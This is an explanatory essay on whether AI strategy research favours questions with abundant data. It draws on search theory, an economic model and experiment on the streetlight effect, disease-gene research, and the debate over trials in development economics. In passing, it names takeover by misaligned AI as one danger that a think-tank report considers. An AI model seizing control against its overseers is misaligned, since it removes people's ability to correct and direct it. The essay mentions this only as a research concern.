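# Streetlight bias in AI strategy research: measurable questions and neglected ones

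## What is the streetlight worry about AI strategy research?

AI strategy research is the study of what governments, companies and others should do about the arrival of advanced AI, including how states might avoid an arms race over the technology, how openly developers should publish, and who should control the most capable systems. Streetlight bias means choosing questions because data on them is available, even though other questions are more worth studying. There is now a great deal of data about AI, and the worry is that AI strategy researchers study the questions it can answer and give too little attention to the rest. The worry centres on three subjects: who will hold power, which values should guide AI and the society that uses it, and where civilisation is heading over decades or longer.

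### The drunkard's search

The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. A policeman helps him search, and when they find nothing, he asks the man whether he really dropped the keys there. The man says he dropped them in the park but is looking here because the light is better.

Early printed versions of the story have neither the drunk nor the keys. In *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traced it to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where a man who lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square. An earlier message in the same thread gives a 1932 version about a five-dollar bill and a 1945 version, from Evan Esar's joke dictionary, that has the drunk and the policeman.

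The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the story to methodology in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on how the behavioural sciences work. He first used it to criticise fellow philosophers for analysing a tidy reconstruction of scientific logic instead of the reasoning scientists use in practice. He thought that much effort in behavioural science itself also suffered from "the principle of the drunkard's search". Noam Chomsky has told the same joke to make a different point, that science looks where the light is because it has no other choice. People who argue about AI strategy disagree in much the same way about whether searching under the light is a fault or a necessity.

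An ethnographer writing in The New Republic defines the streetlight effect as the tendency of researchers to study what is easy to study. The essay's example is research on unequal school results, which mostly happens in classrooms because children are easier to observe there than at home, although many studies show that life outside the classroom matters. The essay also describes a different mistake. Judging by the number of tweets, Hurricane Sandy might seem to have hit Manhattan harder than the New Jersey shore. In that case the question is sensible but the dataset is poor. The worry about AI strategy research is like the classroom example, since it concerns which questions researchers choose.

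### Strategy research and macrostrategy

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field's vocabulary, defines AI strategy research as the study of how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI systems, including the political, economic, military, governance and ethical aspects. The same definition appears in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a 2017 essay by a project manager at Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. The essay is now labelled "no longer endorsed", but the definition is still in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), the Governance of AI Program, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed with Allan Dafoe, described its mission in nearly the same words.

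Work of this kind often starts from questions that nobody has yet stated well. The 2017 essay used the word "disentanglement" for breaking a huge, under-defined problem into parts that other researchers can study. One such problem is whether power over AI will end up with one actor or many. The essay's author admitted to having tried disentanglement and failed. A more recent example is *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It compares high-level views of how to get through the transition safely, with three dangers in mind: takeover by misaligned AI, war brought on by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power.

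Macrostrategy is the broadest part of strategy research, covering which problems matter most and what a good long-run outcome would be. The EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry credits Bostrom with pioneering the field and describes it as the study of how present-day actions may influence humanity's long-term future. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page described the group's programme as a search for "crucial considerations" that shape what is at stake for the future of humanity.

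*Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Forethought as the clearest current example of an organisation doing this work. The topics on Forethought's *Our research* page include AI-enabled autocracies, new weapons of mass destruction, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. The guide also lists the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of how AI development could go, and ACS Research, which studies how humans might lose influence gradually. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy work on AI. They get little feedback because many of the systems and political conditions they theorise about do not exist yet.

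### Where the data is

Researchers who prefer questions with data have many to choose from. The oldest source of data is model evaluations, which score AI systems on fixed tasks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes benchmarks as the main support for research progress in AI.

Usage logs are newer and very detailed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled conversations continuously for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), whereas earlier editions used seven-day samples. The logs show that people ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Anthropic also matches conversations to occupations and their wages, and it linked usage to survey answers from about 9,700 people on how they expect AI to change their work.

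Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is attractive as a measure because it is a single number. Some definitions of a "frontier" model rely on a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations. The threshold is a proxy for how dangerous a model's abilities are, which nobody can measure directly. The Institute for Law & AI warns that compute may not track that danger reliably. US export controls from the 1990s are a precedent. They defined "high-performance computers" by a speed threshold, which the government had to update six times within a decade as ordinary machines got faster.

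Policy documents are now a dataset too. AGORA, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), holds more than 1,000 AI-related laws, regulations and standards, according to CSET's *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool*. Each entry has a summary and is coded by the risks and governance strategies it covers. The full text is free to download from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to sort about a thousand of the documents, and cautions that the collection consists mostly of English-language US government proposals, the majority of them federal. So even within a topic that has data, some questions are much easier to study than others. A student could chart US federal AI bills in a week but would need far longer to do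 the same for most other countries.

### Three subjects and their measurable neighbours

Each of the three subjects central to the worry has a related question that is measurable, meaning researchers can collect observations on it now and check an answer soon.

Power concentration here means a small group using AI to gain largely unchecked power over everyone else. A related measure is market share, the fraction of chatbot users, chip sales or cloud revenue that each company holds. Those figures are useful, but a firm with most of a market may still answer to courts, regulators and customers, and a faction could use AI to run a police state without selling anything. The Institute for Law & AI lists the danger of "stable totalitarianism", in which a small group subjugates the rest of the world for a long time, for instance through advanced surveillance. Sales figures are of little use for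 estimating how likely that is.

Value choice is the question of which values should guide advanced AI and who should decide. A related question that is easier to measure is which values models express. A researcher can put a thousand survey questions to a model in an afternoon and tabulate the replies, but this doesn't establish which replies the model ought to give or who is entitled to decide.

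Forecasts of next year's AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of civilisation's long-run trajectory. Anthropic's survey asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do on its own today and what share they expected in twelve months. Close to six in ten picked a higher band for the later date, and a repeat survey can test whether they were right. Value lock-in is an event that causes one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. One definition that the Institute for Law & AI collected refers to institutions that could pursue fixed values for millions of years, so nobody can score a forecast of that outcome in time to act on the result.

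### Four claims inside the worry

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that most of AI's effects on society are hard to predict in a laboratory, so a policy process that responds only to evidence will neglect some issues simply because they are difficult to study. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay, makes a similar criticism of technical safety research.

Other critics think attention is flowing the opposite way. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that speculation about AI as a possible moral subject crowds out documented injustices such as discriminatory credit systems and biased hiring tools, and it blames funders and the press for favouring the more dramatic story. If that is right, attention does not simply follow data, since documented harms should be among the easiest to study. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that long-term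 risk arguments attach large hypothetical numbers to imagined catastrophes and so draw attention from immediate impacts that are harder to quantify. AlgorithmWatch shares the suspicion of convenient numbers but thinks they hide these immediate impacts. Its argument is a useful warning against treating "near-term" and "measurable" as the same thing.

It is easier to see where these critics disagree if the worry is split into four claims, any of which could be false while the others hold:

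1. Some strategic questions come with far more data than others.
2. Attention follows data: researchers and funders turn to a question because data on it exists.
3. The neglected questions matter at least as much as the ones that researchers study now.
4. More work on the neglected questions would yield something.

An inventory of datasets can test whether some subjects have more data than others. A count of papers cannot show on its own that researchers favour subjects because they have more data, since people may avoid a subject for other reasons. 80,000 Hours mentions several for macrostrategy: few organisations hire for it, those that do are selective, and the topics rarely suggest an immediate policy. Claims about a subject's importance rest on arguments about the stakes, and claims about how productive it is to study rest on the record of people who have tried.

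The worry holds only if all four claims are true. If attention follows data but the neglected questions matter little, then neglecting them does little harm. And if those questions matter enormously but no amount of work would advance them, moving researchers to them would waste the researchers' time.

### Gaps, choices and biases

A gap in coverage means that few people work on a subject or few documents mention it. Leaving a subject alone can be a reasonable choice, for instance because others are handling it or because it will be easier later. *Which questions can't we punt?* gives an analogy for the second reason: people before the industrial revolution could have expected humanity to get much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. Neglect reflects a bias only when the neglected question would have been more worth the effort, but researchers chose another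 because its data was more convenient.

The three can look identical from outside. For example, the Institute for Law & AI's survey reviews 101 definitions of advanced AI across 69 terms but mostly leaves out terms for the kinds of AI people ought to want, such as "ethical AI" or "human-centered AI". This leaves a gap on value choice. But the survey explains that only some of those terms arose in discussions of especially advanced systems, and it describes covering them as valuable future work, so the omission looks like a choice. A thousand papers with the same omission and no stated reason would be stronger evidence of streetlight bias, though still not proof.

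A field can also become biased without anyone in it reasoning badly. *The Field of AI Alignment* imagines a researcher called Bob, whose effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure, but whose progress on *something* is easy to measure. If employers and funders reward visible progress, people like Bob prosper and the field fills with work on easy problems, even if everyone chose their topic in good faith.

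### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Researchers usually decide which questions most deserve effort by comparing their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how valuable a solution would be, tractability is how much progress a given amount of work would bring, and neglectedness is how little work a question receives relative to its importance. Neglectedness matters because early work on a problem tends to make the easiest gains. 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* used these criteria to assess risks from AI, judging them large in scale, neglected by most people and open to steady progress. It added that policy and strategy had become more neglected than technical research.

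A common quantitative version multiplies the parts:

value of one more researcher ≈ importance × tractability ÷ number of researchers already at work

Here tractability means the progress that comes from a given *percentage* increase in work, and dividing by the number of existing researchers accounts for neglect. If two equally important questions have 1,000 and 20 researchers, a newcomer adds 0.1 per cent to the work on the first and 5 per cent to the work on the second. If the questions are equally tractable, the newcomer does fifty times as much good on the second. The first is the better choice only if it is more than fifty times as tractable.

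A ratio that large is quite possible, so a low headcount proves little without an estimate of tractability. Tractability is also hardest to estimate for questions without data, where researchers struggle to tell progress from confident writing. 80,000 Hours accepts that macrostrategy may be hard to advance and that its conclusions are hard to check. It still recommends the work, partly because it thinks earlier macrostrategy widened the range of AI risks that people now work on, and partly because it wants at least some people to look further ahead while most deal with more urgent problems.

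## When is it a mistake to study what is easiest to measure?

The drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight may have started sensibly. A quick look is worthwhile if the keys could be there and he would almost certainly see them. His mistake is to keep looking after he has found nothing, and researchers can make the same mistake. A group of researchers can also end up searching in the wrong place even though each member chose well for themselves.

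### The search rule

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, has an exact rule for where to look. In the standard problem an object lies in one of several boxes. The searcher knows how likely it is to be in each box, how long each box takes to search, and how likely she is to notice the object if she searches the right box. She wants to find it in the shortest expected time. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the solution to Blackwell and, independently, to a 1965 paper by Black. At each step she should search the box with the highest value of

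chance the object is there × chance of finding it if it is there ÷ time the search takes

If she finds nothing, she lowers the chance for that box, raises the chances for the others, and applies the rule again.

Comparing the two possible orders for a pair of searches shows why the rule works. Suppose search A takes one hour and has an 8 per cent chance of finding the object, while search B takes two hours and has a 12 per cent chance. Doing A first delays B by an hour, which matters in the 12 per cent of cases where B would succeed, so the expected delay is 0.12 hours. Doing B first delays A by two hours, which matters in 8 per cent of cases, so the expected delay is 0.16 hours. A should therefore come first, even though B is more likely to succeed.

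Now suppose the drunk thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that his keys are under the lamp and a 90 per cent chance that they are in the dark. A search under the lamp would find the keys nine times in ten if they are there, while a search in the dark would find them one time in twenty if they are there. Each search takes equally long.

| | Under the lamp | In the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the keys are there | 0.1 | 0.9 |
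| Chance a search finds them if they are | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the first search succeeds | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Chance the keys are there after one failed search under the lamp | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| Chance that the next search succeeds | 0.010 | 0.049 |

The man looking for his keys should search under the lamp first, even though he is fairly sure they are elsewhere, because a search there is twice as likely to succeed as one in the dark. If that fails, a search in the dark is five times as likely to succeed as another under the lamp. If he keeps choosing the place where his next search is most likely to succeed, he will search the dark 32 times before returning to the lamp, and by then he will have an 82 per cent chance of having found the keys. If he spent all 33 searches under the lamp, his chance would never exceed 10 per cent.

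The time each search takes can change the answer. If a search in the dark took more than five times as long as a search under the lamp, a second look under the lamp would be the better choice. Similarly, a researcher may be right to stay with an easy question after a disappointing result, but only if the alternatives would take sufficiently longer to study.

Lidbetter also reviews the case where someone hides the object on purpose, as a game between a hider and a searcher. The hider can make every box equally attractive to search first by favouring boxes that are slow or difficult to search. In the drunk's case, that means hiding the keys in the dark about 95 per cent of the time. This is not the hider's best strategy in every version of the game, but it is a reason to trust well-lit places less when an opponent knows where the light falls. A faction planning to seize power with AI, for instance,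 would have good reason to keep its plans out of any published dataset.

### Questions of unequal value

The drunk wants one set of keys, whereas researchers choose among questions whose answers differ greatly in value. The rule extends naturally to their choice:

value of the answer × chance that research can answer the question × chance that a year's work does so if it can ÷ cost of the year

Suppose research can certainly answer a measurable question, the answer is worth 1 unit, and a year's work has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. The answer to a harder question is worth 20 units, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that research can answer it at all, and if it can, each year of work has a 10 per cent chance of success. If a year's work costs the same on either question, its expected value is 0.6 units on the measurable question and 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.0 unit on the harder one.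 The researcher should choose the harder question, although she will probably not have an answer after a year.

With each failed year, she should become more doubtful that the hard question has an answer within reach. If new measurable questions of the same kind keep turning up, she should switch to them after nine failed years, when the yearly value of working on the hard question has fallen below 0.6. If the hard question's answer were worth 10 instead of 20, she should choose the measurable question from the start. High stakes can justify work that will probably fail, but only if the chance of success is high enough.

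Researchers with good data also differ from the drunk looking for his keys, who at least notices that he hasn't found them. These researchers seldom come back with nothing. A tenth study of the same usage logs will probably produce a clear result, and a journal may well publish it, even if the first three studies contained most of what mattered. So failure is a poor signal of when to move on. Researchers have to judge how much the next answer would add, and they can't settle that from the dataset alone.

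### Soluble problems and puzzles

The biologist Peter Medawar argued that researchers should give a great deal of weight to the chance of success. He called research "the art of the soluble" in a 1964 review of a book by Arthur Koestler, according to the quotation collection Today in Science History. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor 2008) quotes more of the passage. "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve," Medawar wrote. He added that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence. He thought this was why some of the most important problems in biology had not yet reached the agenda of practical research.

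The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams held in Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998) that a problem must be soluble to be scientifically important. By that definition, it is always correct to neglect insoluble problems. This is reasonable for a question like how many angels fit on the head of a pin, but less helpful for one like how to stop a small group from using AI to seize a state. People will act on some answer to that second question whether or not scientists have a good one, so even a partial answer has value.

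Medawar's own advice was more demanding than the slogan. He wanted scientists to choose the *most important* of the problems they could solve, and the blog Farnam Street quotes his warning that "dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers." *Ten Simple Rules for Doing Your Best Research, According to Hamming* summarizes the mathematician Richard Hamming's view that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems that he himself believes to be unimportant. Hamming was giving his impression of colleagues, not data, but if he was even roughly right, scientists often choose problems for their solubility alone.

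In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn explained how this can happen to a whole field. He described ordinary science as puzzle-solving. A puzzle tests skill because everyone knows it has a solution, but the puzzle needn't be important. Pressing problems often fail to qualify as puzzles because they may have no solution. Kuhn's examples were a cure for cancer and the design of a lasting peace, which he compared to a jigsaw with pieces picked at random from two different boxes.

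A field's paradigm, meaning the shared theories, methods and model solutions that its members learn from, supplies the puzzles they work on. It can also cut the field off from socially important problems that its members cannot state with their existing tools. Kuhn saw a benefit in this as well as a fault. He believed that such problems can be a distraction, and that sciences advance quickly partly because their members pick problems that only a lack of ingenuity could keep them from solving. He suggested that natural scientists would solve problems faster than social scientists, who more often defend a topic by its social importance.

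But faster progress on puzzles is different from progress on what matters most. Later in the book, Kuhn observed that specialists do all they can to expand the data they can treat precisely and sometimes drop old problems in the process, so a field may grow deeper without growing broader.

Data can also be of little use without a theory to interpret it. Kuhn's example is the eighteenth-century experimenters who measured electrical attraction with pan balances. Their readings were neither simple nor consistent, and nobody could connect them to the rest of electrical research. AI strategy has no settled paradigm, so its researchers may face this problem as often as the one Kuhn described in mature sciences. They can measure something precisely and still not know which strategic question they have answered.

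### How a good-enough project can stop a search

Medawar and Kuhn wrote about which problems scientists choose, but did not work out what happens when many researchers choose at the same time and learn from each other's results. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) built an economic model of this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* and tested it in a laboratory game and on forty years of genetics research. They found that accurate data about one project can leave a group worse off than having no data.

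In the model, several agents choose among several projects, and there are at least as many agents as projects. Each project has a low, medium or high value. The agents start out knowing how common each value is but not which projects have it. In each of two periods, they choose one after another in random order, and they can see what earlier agents chose but not what those agents earned. At the end of each period, everyone learns the value of every project that anyone tried. An agent earns the full value of the project she chose in each period, even if others chose it too.

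When an agent tries an unknown project, she alone gives up what a known project would have earned her, but everyone can use what she learns for free.

Hoelzemann and colleagues give one set of numbers that produces the effect. There are five agents and five projects. A project is worth 0 with a chance of 0.7, 6 with a chance of 0.1, and 15 with a chance of 0.2. An unknown project is therefore worth 3.6 on average:

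0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6

Suppose first that nobody has any data. Every project looks equally good, so the agents lose nothing by spreading out and trying all five. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. In the second period everyone moves to the best project found, which is worth about 11.0 on average. Over the two periods, the expected total is 3.6 + 11.0 = 14.6 for each agent and about 73 for the group.

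Suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. An agent who tries an unknown project instead earns an average of 3.6 in the first period, which is 2.4 less. She has a 0.2 chance of finding a project worth 15, which would earn her 9 more than the known project in the second period, so her expected gain there is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Exploring would lose her 0.6 on average, so she takes the known project in both periods. Every other agent reasons the same way, so the group earns 5 × 12 = 60 and its chance of finding a project worth 15 falls from 67 per cent to zero.

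Each agent has judged her own interests correctly, but the other four would also have gained from her exploring. If she finds a project worth 15, all five can move to it, so her attempt is worth 5 × 1.8 = 9 to the group, and she gives up only 2.4 to make it. In a community of fifty, it would be worth 90, and she would still expect to lose 0.6. Everyone would benefit if somebody explored, but everyone leaves it to somebody else, which economists call free-riding.

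The data does no harm if the agents can coordinate. If one of them took the project known to be worth 6 in the first period while the other four tried the four unknown projects, the group would expect about 77. Without coordination, the group does worse because knowing one project's value changes what each agent wants to do.

The result depends on what the data reveals. Applying the model's formulas to the same numbers gives these outcomes:

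| What everyone knows at the start | Expected group earnings | Chance that the group finds a project worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 67 | 59% |
| One project is worth 6 | 60 | 0% |
| One project is worth 15 | 150 | 100% |

When everyone knows that one project is worthless, they avoid it and explore the other four. The chance of a discovery is a little lower than with no data, because only four projects could still be worth 15. Knowing that a project is excellent is even better, because nobody needs to explore. Only knowledge of a moderately good project stops people from exploring when they still need to.

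### When the effect disappears

The medium project has to be tempting enough to keep agents from exploring, but not so valuable that the group should stay with it. In this example, its value must lie between about 5.5 and 7.5. Below that range, an individual does better by exploring. Above it, the group earns more by settling on the known medium project than it would have with no data.

The effect also depends on the chance of a high-value project. With the three values and the 0.1 chance of a medium project held fixed, it appears only if between about 14 and 22.5 per cent of projects are worth 15. If such projects are more common, somebody will look for them, and if they are rarer, the group does no worse by staying with the medium project than it would with no data. So the model describes a risk that arises when major discoveries are uncommon but not too uncommon, and does not imply that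 data usually misleads researchers.

A longer future also encourages exploration. If there were three periods instead of two, an agent who found a project worth 15 would benefit from it twice, so the chance of finding one would be worth 3.6 instead of 1.8. That is more than the 2.4 she gives up by exploring, so at least one agent would explore. Researchers on one-year contracts have less reason to take such a risk than researchers who can expect to build on a discovery for a decade.

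Competition also weakens the effect. Hoelzemann and colleagues limited how many agents can profit from the same project, with later arrivals earning nothing from it. With a limit of three, two of the five agents have to look elsewhere, and the group has a 36 per cent chance of finding a project worth 15. With a limit of one, four agents explore, and the known medium project no longer reduces exploration.

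Science is probably closer to the version without competition. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite Hill and Stein's finding that projects beaten to a discovery still receive about 79 per cent as many citations as the ones that came first. A scientist who follows others therefore still gets most of the credit.

### The gem experiment

To see whether people behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online game in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly in their twenties, recruited from a student pool in Vienna. Groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain held a topaz (60 per cent chance), a ruby (20 per cent) or a diamond (20 per cent), worth 1, 6 and 11 in a typical version. As in the model, players chose in turn, saw the gems the group had uncovered, then chose again. In some rounds, players knew at the start what one mountain held. Everyone played 20 rounds,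 which gave 720 group rounds. In 480 of those, any number of players could each earn the full value of the same mountain.

In those 480 rounds, groups that knew a ruby's location earned about 5 per cent less than groups with no data. The share of unknown mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower. In rounds that contained a diamond, groups with no data always found one, while groups that knew a ruby's location found one only 46 per cent of the time. With statistical controls, the drop was 56 percentage points. Knowing a topaz's location had no clear effect, and knowing a diamond's location raised earnings sharply.

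Groups that knew about the ruby earned 4.8 more in the first period but 8.0 less in the second, in the same units as the gems' values. Someone who judged the data about the ruby by its early results would have concluded that it was useful.

According to the model, nobody should have explored once the ruby was known, yet these groups still tried 45 per cent of the unknown mountains, so they lost less in earnings than predicted. With gems worth 1, 6 and 11, the model implies that a group with a known ruby should earn 60, nearly 8 per cent less than the figure of about 65 for a group without data. More risk-averse players were less likely to leave the ruby, so a field that attracts adventurous people might suffer less from the effect.

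The other 240 rounds tested competition. In 120 of them, only three players could profit from a mountain, and a known ruby no longer had a clear effect on earnings. It still reduced exploration by 20 percentage points and the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points, although the evidence for the fall in discoveries was weak. These results are less certain than the main one because they come from only 120 rounds. In the remaining 120, only one player could profit, and the ruby made no difference to exploration or discovery.

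The abstract of an earlier version of *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* reported a 17 per cent loss in individual payoffs and a 54 per cent lower chance of finding the best project. In the later version, the effect on discovery is almost the same, but the effect on payoffs is much smaller. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good-enough option discourages discovery than it is of how much people lose as a result.

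### The search for disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked for the effect in real research. Scientists looking for the genes that cause a disease have more than 19,000 candidates, and they can read what others have already found. Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, shows what may go wrong. A 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers followed it up. Scientists didn't identify the real cause, mutations in a different gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak candidates, and researchers searched more widely. They found the responsible gene in 1991, eight years earlier than for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received similar numbers of publications.

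Two cases could be a coincidence, so the team assembled data on 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019. They used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and classed the top tenth of scores as breakthroughs, the next 30 per cent as medium and the rest as low. They compared diseases whose highest-scoring gene before 2000 was medium with those whose highest-scoring gene was low. If early progress always helped, the diseases with medium genes should have done better afterwards.

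In Hoelzemann and colleagues' main analysis, which covers 4,760 diseases, those with an early medium gene were about 11 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough, and the delay was about 1.7 years. The headline figures of 16 percentage points and 2.8 years match their estimates for diseases with more than 25 publications. Diseases with an early medium gene also saw roughly 20 per cent fewer new genes explored per paper.

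The timing fits the explanation. The number of new genes per paper fell by about 24 per cent after scientists found a first medium gene for a disease, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The chance that medium genes would prove crucial for related diseases doesn't seem to explain why scientists stayed with them, since this rarely happened.

However, the diseases with medium early genes might simply have been harder. To deal with this, the team used the fact that many human genes have a close counterpart in mice. These genes are cheaper to study, and scientists tend to study them first. For some diseases, a large share of these genes happen to be medium ones, so scientists are more likely to come across a medium gene early for reasons of convenience. Of the 27 candidate genes for Tangier disease with a mouse counterpart, 7 were medium, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

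This method gives far larger estimates: a 60-point lower chance of a breakthrough and a delay of 15.9 years. They are not comparable with the 11 points and 1.7 years because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had a breakthrough before 2000. The method also assumes that a large share of medium mouse genes affects later breakthroughs only through what scientists find early. That may not be true, since a disease with many medium genes may have fewer excellent ones to find.

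Other checks gave mixed results. When the team looked only at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, where there was certainly one to find, the delay shrank to about 0.7 years and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The drop in breakthroughs also became small and uncertain when they ended the early period in 1995 instead of 2000. The scores also rise with the number of publications and with evidence from mice, so a gene can score higher partly because scientists paid it attention.

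The effect on breakthroughs was clearest for diseases that few scientists studied, where it reached about 17 points. For the diseases that the most scientists studied, the estimate was smaller but so imprecise that the true effect could be large or zero. The genetics results support the claim that a promising early find narrows later research, but they provide much less clear evidence of how many breakthroughs are lost as a result.

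### How well the model fits AI strategy

AI strategy research shares the model's main feature, that the person who explores bears the burden and everyone gets the results. Strategy researchers mostly publish their work openly. A researcher who spends a year on how a small group might seize power with AI loses that year if she gets nowhere, but if she succeeds, every government and company can use her work.

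In other fields, career pressures can strongly influence which questions researchers choose. *From 'making lists' to conducting 'well-rounded' studies*, a study of soil microbial ecology, describes how researchers look for "do-able" problems. Many groups lack stable funding, so a problem has to fit the size and length of a grant. Researchers also consider whether it will yield enough publications to keep them competitive. Strategy researchers who depend on short grants have similar reasons to prefer a project that is certain to produce a report.

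In the model, data shows how valuable a project is, whereas a large dataset on AI usage mainly makes certain questions easier to answer. That corresponds to better light in the search rule, but it doesn't establish that the answers are worth having. The model applies best once researchers have learned that work with such data reliably brings readers, citations and further grants. The measurable project then becomes a known 6, at least for their careers, though its value to society might be higher or lower.

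AI strategy also has far more open questions than people to study them. The model assumes at least as many agents as projects, so that a group without data can try everything. So few people work on macrostrategy that most questions would go unexplored even if nobody herded. The effect is still possible, since geneticists also faced more candidates than they could study. But a question may be unstudied only because there are too few researchers.

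Nobody in AI strategy knows how common high-value projects are. The agents in the model know that one project in five is worth 15. If only one in ten were, settling for the known project would leave them no worse off than having no data. Two researchers could accept the model and still disagree about whether their field explores too little, because one thinks important insights are common enough to look for and the other does not.

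A deeper difficulty is that the value of a strategy project may remain unknown even after the work is done. In the model, by contrast, everyone learns at the end of the period what a project is worth. *From ideas to studies*, a guide to choosing research questions, compares a researcher to someone searching a beach for her lost wristwatch, who can describe it in detail and will recognise it when she finds it. This is often true of geneticists, but not of an author who argues that decisions made this decade about digital minds will shape the next thousand years. Ten years later, her readers may still disagree about whether she discovered anything.

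In the example with five agents, one exploration costs 2.4 and is worth 9 to the group if everyone recognises a high-value project when somebody finds it. If they recognise it only some of the time, the benefit shrinks in proportion, and below about 27 per cent even the group loses by exploring. Individuals also have less reason to explore, so researchers who can't tell good work from bad will avoid hard questions more, and will more often be right to do so.

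That threshold falls as the number of people who can use a discovery grows. With fifty agents instead of five, exploring benefits the group overall even if the agents recognise only 3 per cent of high-value projects. Many governments, companies and researchers could use a good answer to the question of how to prevent AI-enabled tyranny, so looking for one can be worthwhile even if people rarely recognise good answers, but not if nobody can.

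## Has abundant data narrowed research in other fields?

Geneticists looking for the cause of a disease tried fewer new genes once they had a moderately promising one. Development economics is a closer comparison to AI strategy because it also deals with policy. It asks why some countries are poor and what governments and donors can do about it. Like AI strategy, it has small questions that researchers can test within a few years and very large ones that they can't.

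### The dispute over trials in development economics

In the 2000s, development economists began running many more randomised controlled trials. In a trial, researchers randomly choose which people or villages get a programme, such as cheap fertiliser, and later compare them with those that didn't get it. Because chance decided who got the programme, a large difference between the groups is probably the programme's effect. Critics worried that economists would come to study only what they could randomise.

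Deaton's *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010) used the streetlight story in this dispute, but to criticize a related method called instrumental variables. Economists use this method when they can't run a trial. They look for an event that changed who got a policy but didn't otherwise affect the outcome, and treat it as if it were a lottery.

His example is a study of whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. The economist starts from an equation like this:

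poverty in a city = a constant + θ × (1 if the city has a station, 0 if not) + other influences

Here θ is the effect of a station. Comparing cities with and without stations would be misleading, because governments may build stations in places that are already prosperous. So the economist might instead use a government decision to designate some cities as special infrastructure areas, or an earthquake that happened to destroy some stations.

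If θ were the same everywhere, studies based on either event would estimate the same effect. But stations probably help some cities more than others, and the method gives the average effect only for cities where the event determined whether they had a station. Economists call this the local average treatment effect, or LATE. Suppose a station lowers the poverty rate by 1 percentage point in small towns that build one only when the government designates them, and by 5 points in the industrial cities that the earthquake hit. A study based on designation would find an effect of 1 point and a study based on the earthquake would find 5, and neither is necessarily the average for all cities.

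Deaton complained that economists often picked the event first and let it determine which question they answered. In his version of the streetlight story, they could partly steer the lamp themselves, but they leave its direction to chance and afterwards insist that they had been searching for whatever it happened to show. This differs slightly from picking a topic because it has data, since the economist starts with a question worth asking but ends up answering a related one.

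Deaton objected that even a well-run trial of a project is "too narrow and too local" to show what works in development. He wanted experimenters to test *why* a project works, since an explanation might apply elsewhere, and he welcomed signs that they had begun to do this. He also didn't want economists to give up on large questions for which the data were poor. When some proposed abandoning statistical work on whether foreign aid raises growth, Deaton replied that people would still make claims about aid and would support them with whichever episodes suited their position.

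Imbens (2009) defended both methods in *Better LATE Than Nothing*. Imbens, who had helped introduce the LATE, argued that a credible answer about some people is better than an unreliable answer about everyone. He imagined California deciding whether to cut class sizes. The state could consult a trial from Tennessee, a study of Israeli schools and a study of natural variation in class size in Connecticut. None of them answers California's question, but each should shift the state's expectations, and together they are more informative than any one alone.

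Imbens also separated the choice of question from the choice of method. He thought a trial gives the most reliable evidence once economists have chosen a question it can answer. But he conceded that his main concern about the trend was that researchers might avoid questions where randomisation is difficult or impossible, such as those about macroeconomic policy and company mergers. He also pointed out that scientists came to accept, without any direct experimental evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer, although it took them a long time.

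So Deaton and Imbens disagreed about how much a local answer is worth, but neither thought that economists should drop a question because they couldn't randomise it. Counting papers is a partial test of whether economists have dropped such questions.

### Did trials crowd out growth and institutions?

In the World Bank's *Have RCTs taken over development economics?*, the economist David McKenzie reported figures that Esther Duflo, a leading advocate of randomized trials, had presented for the top five economics journals. The number of papers that were not randomized trials can be calculated by subtraction.

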